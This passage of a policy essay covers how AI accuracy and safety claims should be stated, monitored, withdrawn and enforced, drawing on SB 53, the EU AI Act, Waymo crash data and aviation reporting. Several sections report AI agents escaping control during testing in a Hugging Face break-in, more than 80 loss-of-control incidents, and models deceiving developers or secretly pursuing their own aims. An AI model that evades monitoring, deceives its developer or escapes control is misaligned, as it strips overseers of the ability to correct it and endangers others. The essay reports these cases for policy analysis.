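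Even when those rules apply, the AI Act will require providers in sectors with equivalent reporting rules, including finance and medical devices, to report only breaches of fundamental rights, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The draft guidance also expects anyone using a high-risk system to tell its provider about a serious incident within 24 hours. But someone has to recognise the incident first, and when a credit model wrongly rejects an applicant, the result looks like any other rejection.

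California's law has already met a serious case, and didn't cover it. O’Melveny, a law firm, lists the four kinds of incident that developers must report under SB 53:

- someone gains access to a model's weights (its learned parameters), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this leads to death or injury;
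- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring.

The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody. LawAI, a legal research institute, concludes that the first three categories didn't apply and that it was unclear whether the fourth did, because the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An official in the state emergency-services office said at an August hearing that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the news site Mission Local. The public learned of the break-in because Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI disclosed its models' role days later, KQED reports.

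OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, then asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). In November, Newsom announced the next steps towards mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

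In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy, and note that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. They also want California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The public will still have limited evidence. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the annual reports, which start in January 2027, will combine the incidents and leave out names. If a report gave only a total, without listing the incidents or stating how much the systems were used, readers couldn't calculate an incident rate or compare the total with another source.

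### Waymo's crash comparisons

Waymo publishes one of the most detailed safety claims for any AI system in use, and updates it regularly. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas. Waymo compares their crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
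|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The human benchmark comes from police reports and official estimates of miles driven. It covers passenger vehicles in the counties where Waymo operates, on the types of road its service uses, excluding freeways. Waymo also adjusts it for where in each county its cars drive, which is importance weighting applied to miles instead of test cases. If human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do 30% of their driving downtown, their average is 3.2. A taxi company that does 80% of its driving downtown should be compared with 5.2 instead. If the company's own rate is 3, that is 42% lower than the rate for human drivers on the same streets, but only 6% lower than the unadjusted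 average.

According to a federal estimate, 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and Waymo raises the human injury rate it uses as a benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 and Waymo would still have 74% fewer injury crashes. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes.

The injury comparison has changed little as the mileage has grown. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues) found 85% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles, to October 2023. Waymo's rate has since risen from 0.41 to 0.67 per million miles, but the earlier figure represents only about three crashes, so the increase isn't good evidence that the cars have become less safe. The human benchmark also rose, from 2.80 to 3.77, as Waymo served different places and changed its method. Because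 such changes affect how the two percentages compare, Waymo (2025) keeps old versions of its data available and explains each change.

A running total, like any average since release, can hide a recent decline. EVwire's *Waymo safety update* gives the totals to March 2026, when Waymo had driven about 220 million miles. Subtracting them from the June totals gives a reduction in injury crashes of roughly 80% to 85% for the latest three months, with no sign of a decline. The reduction for serious injuries rose from 94% to 95% over the same period, but each percentage implies only about three crashes by Waymo cars. One more crash would lower the latest figure to 93%. Waymo takes the severity of these crashes from police reports, some of which arrive after it publishes.

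Hawkins (2026) reports that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Waymo replies that the federal order requires it to report every crash with an alleged injury, and that the regulator can investigate if reports seem to be missing. That is a good answer for injury crashes, but the comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if the car may have contributed, for example by braking suddenly and causing two other cars to collide. Waymo excludes these because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. This makes the comparison fairer, but the figures don't cover all the harm the cars may cause.

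The average human driver is also a low bar, since the benchmark includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Waymo answers that it wants to measure the effect of replacing the driving that happens now, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. That is reasonable, but it means the data show only that Waymo's cars crash less than the mix of drivers around them, not how they compare with a careful driver in a new car.

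Waymo's own researchers did most of this work, which is another reason for caution. They published their methods in peer-reviewed papers, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), and anyone can download the data and try a different benchmark. Some limits would remain whoever did the analysis. The human mileage data are annual averages, so Waymo can't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. None of Waymo's five areas gets much snow. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers might have had about three deaths in the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a precise comparison of deaths alone.

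### Whether mandatory reports deter candour

A common objection to compulsory reporting is that people hide mistakes they could be punished for admitting. The best evidence comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

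The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess errors to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It removes names before sharing anything, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. The scheme has received more than two million reports. NASA warns against calculating error rates from them, because nobody knows what share of errors people report.

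This record is good evidence that confidentiality encourages people to report near misses. It is weaker evidence against compulsory reporting, because aviation has that too. Airlines must report accidents, and a separate federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates them whether or not the airline wants it to. The confidential scheme doesn't protect anyone from the consequences of an accident or a crime. The protection it does offer is for individuals, while the AI laws mostly put the duty to report on companies, which may have far more to lose from disclosure.

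In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI voluntarily gave METR's team more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, far more than any of the laws would have required. But OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information from the published report. METR acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* objected to these terms and proposed that the law require investigations of incidents above a set severity.

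Companies can be evasive in compulsory reports too. Cruise, a competitor of Waymo, did not say in its early reports on an October 2023 crash that its car had dragged a pedestrian along the road. The federal regulator fined the company $1.5 million in 2024. A legal duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for problems. SB 53's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that monitors less may have less to report.

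Aviation seems the best model for AI. It combines compulsory reports and outside investigation for serious incidents with confidential reports, protected from penalties, for near misses. The compulsory part should cover events like the Hugging Face break-in, which was serious even though it injured nobody. It will be harder to enforce for AI than for road crashes, which usually leave a damaged car and often a witness, a police report or an insurance claim. When a chatbot gives dangerous advice, the only record may be a conversation on the developer's own servers.

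## How to state, update and withdraw a claim

Suppose a company that sells a credit model to lenders advertises that "our credit model is 92 percent accurate". It tested the model on 10,000 past loans, 800 of which defaulted within 12 months:

| Model's rating | Loans | Defaulted | Did not default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 800 | 400 | 400 |
| Low risk | 9,200 | 400 | 8,800 |

If "high risk" counts as a prediction of default, the model was right about 400 + 8,800 = 9,200 loans. The advertised figure is therefore correct but useless, because a model that rated every loan as low risk would also have been right about 9,200 loans.

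### From a slogan to a full claim

The company can start by describing its test properly:

1. It picks a measure that matters to a lender. Of the loans rated as low risk, 4.3% defaulted, compared with 8% of all the loans. A lender that had turned down the high-risk ones would have cut its default rate almost in half.
2. It names the version, 3.2, and the cut-off. The model rates a loan as high risk if the predicted chance of default is 20% or more, and a different cut-off would change the 4.3%.
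3. It describes the loans, which were personal loans of up to $10,000 that two lenders had approved under their own rules. The figure doesn't cover applicants whom those lenders turned down.
4. It gives the dates. The lenders made the loans between January and June 2025, and the company followed each one for 12 months.
5. It adds a 95% interval, which runs from 3.9% to 4.8%.
6. It states whether the model influenced the outcomes. Here it didn't, because the lenders hadn't seen the scores, but that could change if lenders use the scores to set interest rates.

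All of this describes the past. To make a claim about new loans, the company has to assume that certain things stay the same. It can monitor each assumption and set a *trigger*, a result fixed in advance that obliges it to review, correct or withdraw the claim:

| Assumption | Monitor | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system still runs as tested | Rescore 500 stored applications every night | Any score changes | Suspend the claim until the company finds the cause |
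| New borrowers resemble the tested ones | Recalculate expected defaults from each month's mix of scores | More than 5% expected among low-risk loans | Publish a figure for the new mix within 30 days |
| Lenders don't set interest rates by the score | Compare rates with those in the test, allowing for market changes | Average rate up by two points | Suspend the claim for that lender |
| Applicants haven't learned to game the score | Count predictions just under the 20% cut-off | Twice the share in the test | Investigate |
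| People with the same score default as often as before | Count missed payments after three months | 1.5 times the rate in the test | Investigate |
| The default rate for low-risk loans is at most 5% | Count defaults after 12 months | 112 or more among 1,800 loans | Withdraw the claim or publish a worse figure |

Only the last row tests the claim itself. The others test what supports it. If the mix of borrowers changes, the claim may still be true, so the company should recalculate the figure before withdrawing the claim. In either case, it should tell existing customers, who may have set their interest rates using the old figure, and keep the old version available with the date and reason for the change.

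The figure of 112 assumes that customers make 1,800 low-risk loans a quarter. At a default rate of exactly 5%, they would see about 90 defaults, and chance alone would produce 112 or more only about 1.2% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm in four tests a year is therefore less than 5%.

The claim also needs a date on which it lapses unless the company renews it. Suppose the company publishes it on 1 October 2026. Loans from the last quarter of 2026 will all be 12 months old by the end of 2027, so the claim could lapse on 31 January 2028, a month after the first back-test falls due. With an earlier date, the claim would lapse before anyone had the outcomes needed to renew it. A much later date would let the company skip the back-test without consequence. By 31 January 2028, the oldest loans in the original test will be three years old.

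The result is short enough for a brochure, with the table of monitors attached:

> Version 3.2 rated 9,200 of 10,000 past personal loans as low risk, and 4.3% of these defaulted within 12 months (95% interval 3.9% to 4.8%). Two lenders made the loans between January and June 2025, after their own checks and without seeing our scores. Under the same conditions, we expect at most 5% of new low-risk loans to default. If the rate rises to 7%, we have at least a 90% chance of detecting it within 18 months. This claim lapses on 31 January 2028.

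### Past results, forecasts and commitments to detect

The brochure reports a past result (4.3% defaulted), forecasts performance (at most 5% will default), and commits the company to detecting a stated decline within a stated time.

A claim about a past result is the easiest kind to keep true. If the company counted correctly in 2026, the 4.3% figure will still be true in 2036, and an outsider with the same records could check it. But buyers care about their own future loans and will read the figure as a forecast, even if the company doesn't intend it as one. A developer can exploit this by advertising a flattering old result and, when the system no longer performs as well, pointing out that the claim only described the past.

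A lender needs the forecast to set its interest rates, but a forecast can fail through nobody's fault, for example in a recession. Developers protect themselves with phrases like "under the same conditions", which can excuse any failure, since some condition has always changed. The table of monitors limits this excuse, because the company can hardly blame the conditions if no trigger on them went off before defaults rose.

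The developer has more control over detecting a decline than over preventing one. It can't stop a recession, but it can collect outcomes and test them on schedule. To check the commitment without waiting for a real decline, an auditor can feed the monitor made-up records with a 7% default rate and see whether it raises the alarm.

However, the commitment does not guarantee how well the model works, and a lot of harm can happen before an alarm. The 18 months in the brochure allow up to three months for the next full quarter to begin, three months of lending, and 12 months for the last of those loans to mature. Customers would make 10,800 low-risk loans in that time. If 7% of them defaulted instead of 5%, there would be 216 extra defaults. Early missed payments might reveal the problem sooner, but they are less reliable.

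Commitments to detect a decline should be much more common, because a forecast is of little use if nobody would notice that it was wrong. They work best alongside a forecast, because a customer who knows only that the company would notice a rise in the failure rate to 7% can't tell whether to expect 2% or 6%.

### Safety cases that change in use

A *safety case* is a more elaborate way to connect a claim with its support. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines it as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular context. Its four parts are objectives, arguments, evidence and scope. Safety cases spread after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led people to doubt that following a list of rules made companies think hard about the dangers of their own systems.

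For an AI model, the argument might be that the model can't help anyone make a dangerous pathogen because it lacks the knowledge. The evidence would be test results, and the scope would be one version of the model with particular tools. If the developer later gives the model access to a library of scientific papers, the test results don't change, but they no longer support the argument.

A safety case needs to specify when it should be revised. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model could not secretly pursue its own aims. The reviewers found that the case did not define the system it covered or summarize the remaining risk. They recommend that any safety case in use state which model version, uses and level of ability it covers. They also want the developer to reassess it after a model update, a jump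 in capabilities, a change in how people use the model, or news of a new threat.

The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and usually decides when to revise it, unless a law or contract gives that power to someone else. *Safety cases for frontier AI* acknowledges the criticism that safety cases create false assurance, since a good one is very hard to write and hard for outsiders to review. Publishing the triggers for revision partly helps, because outsiders who can't judge the whole argument can still see that the case wasn't revised after the model changed.

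UL 4600, a voluntary American standard for driverless vehicles first published in 2020, ties measurements to the safety case through *safety performance indicators*. Each indicator consists of a measurement and a threshold for one claim in the case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that claim is false and the company has to fix the system or revise the case, even if nobody was hurt.

For example, a company might claim that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. If it counted these violations, it could discover a problem like the one Waymo had in Austin without waiting for a school district to complain. People would need to review some of the video to get the count, because a car that doesn't recognise a stopped school bus won't record that it passed one.

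Under UL 4600, the company chooses its own indicators and thresholds, and an independent assessor checks whether the safety case is coherent. The standard doesn't set an acceptable number of crashes or missed buses, so two companies could both conform to it while tolerating very different risks.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Makers of medical devices normally need a new FDA review before they release a significant change. Since the law changed in December 2022, they can ask the FDA to approve certain future changes along with the device, through a *predetermined change control plan*. The agency's guidance for AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, describes three parts of a plan: the changes the maker intends, how it will develop and test them, and an assessment of their risks and benefits.

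Suppose a company sells software that finds broken bones in X-rays and wants to retrain it every year on images from new hospitals. Its plan, which the FDA approves beforehand, might require each new version to find at least 90% of fractures on a fresh test set and to perform no worse than the current version on children. A version that passes can go out without another FDA review. If a version fails, the company can't release it under the plan. The company also has to go back to the FDA if it wants the software to detect tumours as well.

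This arrangement makes sense for planned updates because the company sets the pass mark before it knows the result. But the plan takes effect when the company wants to make a change. If a hospital buys different X-ray machines and the software stays the same, the plan may not require anyone to act.

In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect and correct changes over time (FDA, 2025). According to the law firm Covington, the agency asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how organisations should respond to a decline in performance. The agency stressed that the questions did not signal new requirements.

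### A disputed revision by OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out which safeguards the company will use when a model becomes dangerously capable. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards that the framework required for such models. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research.

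In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently over long periods. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. It also said it had no definitive way to measure such independence and had relied on indirect tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode answered that the original wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

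Whoever is right about the wording, the revision was badly timed. OpenAI narrowed a safety commitment, or at least its apparent meaning, in the report on the model that benefited from the change. A dated notice before the release, with the old text, the new text and the reason, would have let people judge the change separately from the product. OpenAI did better the same month when it explained in detail why it would stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores.

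### Legal duties and their dates

| Rule | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Declare the accuracy of high-risk systems; limit feedback loops in systems that keep learning | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 72 | Monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime | Formally 2 August 2026; in practice, probably the same dates as Article 15 |
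| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Keep safety reports on the riskiest models up to date | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | 1 January 2026 |
| US advertising law | Have evidence before making a factual claim | Already in force |

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and the metrics used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy that users can expect and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. The Act will therefore require a forecast as well as a past result, but not a margin of uncertainty or a date on which the claim expires.

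The feedback-loop provision covers systems that continue to learn after release. Their providers must reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any loops that remain. The provision would clearly cover a hospital model that learns every night from patients whose treatment it influenced. It does not seem to cover a fixed model that its developer retrains once a year, although that model's outputs shape its next training data in much the same way.

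The Digital Omnibus, which postponed these rules, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, says Europe's standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025 and have so far published one relevant standard, on quality management. Companies therefore still lack an agreed EU method for measuring the accuracy they will have to declare.

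The amendments also create an odd incentive to leave systems unchanged. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sells a credit model in November 2027 and never redesigns it may never have to declare its accuracy under Article 15, while a competitor that substantially improves its model will. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

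Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform, to check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy. The amendments didn't explicitly postpone it, but like Article 73 on incident reports, it probably has little effect until the rules on high-risk systems start. The European Commission originally had to prescribe a binding template for the monitoring plan. It now has until 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk rules apply, to publish guidance with a template instead. An Austrian Parliament document on the original proposal describes the change as offering more flexibility. This will suit companies with unusual products but may make their plans harder to compare.

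Developers of the most capable general-purpose models who sign the EU's code of practice give the AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable. They must update the report if they have reason to think that a change in the model, a serious incident or new evidence has materially undermined that explanation. If they plan a change to the model that would undermine it, they must update the report before making the change. They also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, for instance when the model hasn't changed. The developer makes the first judgement, and the AI Office can question it. Signing is voluntary, and according to the European Parliament's timeline, following the code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, whereas following an official standard would.

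California's SB 53 requires incident reports and forbids "any materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from the most powerful models (quoted in *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*). The law firm ZwillGen adds that large developers may not mislead people about how they manage those risks or whether they follow their own published frameworks, which they must review every year. The law doesn't cover more ordinary false claims, such as a wrong accuracy figure for a credit model. A California Assembly analysis shows that legislators weakened the bill before passing it. They exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

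US advertising law covers more products. When a company makes a factual claim, it must have a reasonable basis for it, and it must have any tests its advertisement mentions. Continuing to run an advertisement after it becomes false can be deceptive. But a company can usually comply by dropping the claim, without telling people who already bought the product. Workado had to email its customers only because its settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required it.

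### Enforcement so far

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises patients' records for hospitals, advertised fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000 summaries. By the rule of three, supporting that figure would take about 300,000 checked summaries with no severe hallucinations. The Texas attorney general alleged that the company's accuracy figures were probably wrong and settled with it in September 2024. Under the settlement, if Pieces advertises such a measure again, it must either explain what the measure means and how it was calculated, or hire an independent auditor to support it. The company denied wrongdoing and paid no fine.

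Other cases concern much vaguer assurances. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that the company falsely told users that ChatGPT was safe (Fortune, 2026). According to PPC Land, the complaint also cites a study that found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers about world events. The study tested several chatbots on news questions, so it is poor evidence about the promises of safety for teenagers that the complaint also disputes.

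California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation and court orders to change the company's practices. According to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI said that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published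 detailed technical and independent reports since the incident.

These are allegations, and the parties will probably argue at length about what phrases like "appropriate safeguards" promised. Claims with a threshold and a date would be easier to enforce, which may be one reason companies avoid making them.

SB 53 has had less visible effect. When Nolan asked about the Midas Project's complaint, the attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

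### Would anyone read a full claim?

A borrower comparing lenders won't study six monitors, and a developer could bury an important limit among many trivial ones. Companies can mostly solve both problems by publishing a short version of the claim alongside the full one. The short version should include whatever would change the reader's decision. For the credit model, that is the default rate, the kind of loan and the date the claim lapses: "In tests on personal loans up to $10,000, 4.3% of those we rated low risk defaulted within a year (valid to January 2028)."

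The full version of a claim still matters if few people read it, because a bank's analysts, a journalist or a competitor can use it to catch an error for everyone else. But it can't make up for a misleading short version. If the model works only for people in steady jobs, the short version has to include that limit.

### Triggers that never go off

A company that chooses its own triggers can set them where they will never embarrass it. If the credit company promised to act only when 15% of low-risk borrowers default, it could keep its claim through a disaster. The best remedy is to publish how likely each trigger is to go off at different levels of decline. For the rule of 112 defaults in 1,800 loans, the chances in any one quarter are:

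| True default rate | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 6% | 36% |
| 7% | 91% |
| 8% | over 99% |

A lender that would lose money at 6% can see that this monitor isn't good enough for it. The company can also test its triggers on old data, such as loans from before the 2008 financial crisis, to see whether they would have gone off in time. Dolin and colleagues recommend basing the tolerated decline in a medical model on what would matter clinically, and a lender could use the point where its loans become unprofitable. Someone with no stake in the claim should approve the choice and be able to get the model withdrawn, as in the "effective challenge" that US bank regulators call for.

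### When correction costs more than silence

Correcting a claim exposes a developer to bad press and lawsuits, which a competitor may avoid by never checking its own claims. California's complaint uses OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and other companies' lawyers may conclude that it is safer not to count such incidents. But the case also shows that failing to disclose incidents can be used against a company. According to Xinhua, the state points out that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of them.

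Lapse dates reduce the stigma of revising a claim, because if every claim expires, companies routinely publish new figures and a missing one looks suspicious. The law could help by penalizing a prompt correction less than leaving a false claim uncorrected. SB 53 partly does this by exempting good-faith statements, but a company that never checked its claim could also say it acted in good faith. A court would then have to decide whether it was reasonable to rely on, say, a two-year-old test. Regulators should therefore tie any leniency to a schedule of checks that the company carried out. Even then, a company that corrects a claim could lose customers to a less honest competitor, at least until someone tests both products.

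### What monitoring costs a small company

Monitoring has fixed costs that a large company can spread over more customers. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) cites a European Commission estimate that complying with the Act will cost €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. That covers much more than monitoring, but it would be a noticeable expense for a start-up and not for a large bank.

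Small companies also collect data slowly, and money can't easily solve that. If the credit company's customers made only 50 low-risk loans a month, they would take about three years to make 1,800, and it would take another year to learn how the last ones turned out.

The EU has responded partly by simplifying documents for smaller firms. This is reasonable for paperwork, but a small company's model can harm a borrower just as badly as a large company's. It would be better to let small companies claim less than to let them support the same claims with weaker evidence. The credit company could report its past result, set an early lapse date, and admit that it can't detect a rise to 7% within a useful time. Several small companies could also share the fixed costs of tracking outcomes by paying a credit bureau to do it using the same definitions, but each would still need enough loans of its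 own to support a claim about its model.

### The case for certification before release

An independent body could instead test each system before release and keep bad ones off the market. This would protect people before they are exposed, whereas 216 extra defaults could happen before the credit company's monitor raised an alarm. Every product would face the same test, so buyers could compare them without reading tables of assumptions. The developer also wouldn't judge its own claim. A promise to detect problems afterwards does very little good when the harm is irreversible, such as when a model helps someone release a deadly virus.

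These are strong reasons to test dangerous systems before release, but a certificate can become outdated afterward. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that aircraft software is frozen after certification, while developers keep changing AI systems through retraining, new data and new tools. A certificate for Claude Code at the start of March 2026 would have described a product that Anthropic changed three times in the next seven weeks. If every such change required a new certificate, developers would be slower to repair faults. A certificate can also become outdated when the system is frozen, for example if borrowers learn how to game a credit model.

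Ziosi and her co-authors describe a related problem for lawmakers, who may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early and leave people unprotected if they wait. A certification test written in 2024 might not have covered an attack like the multi-agent break-in of 2026. That break-in also happened during an evaluation, so certification before public release would have come too late to prevent it.

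A certifier could handle some of this by naming the version and conditions it tested, approving certain changes in advance as the FDA does, and setting an expiry date. Stricter testing before release would also leave fewer problems for the developer to discover through harm to users. But someone still has to check whether the conditions on the certificate hold, and for a credit model that means waiting to see whether borrowers repay.
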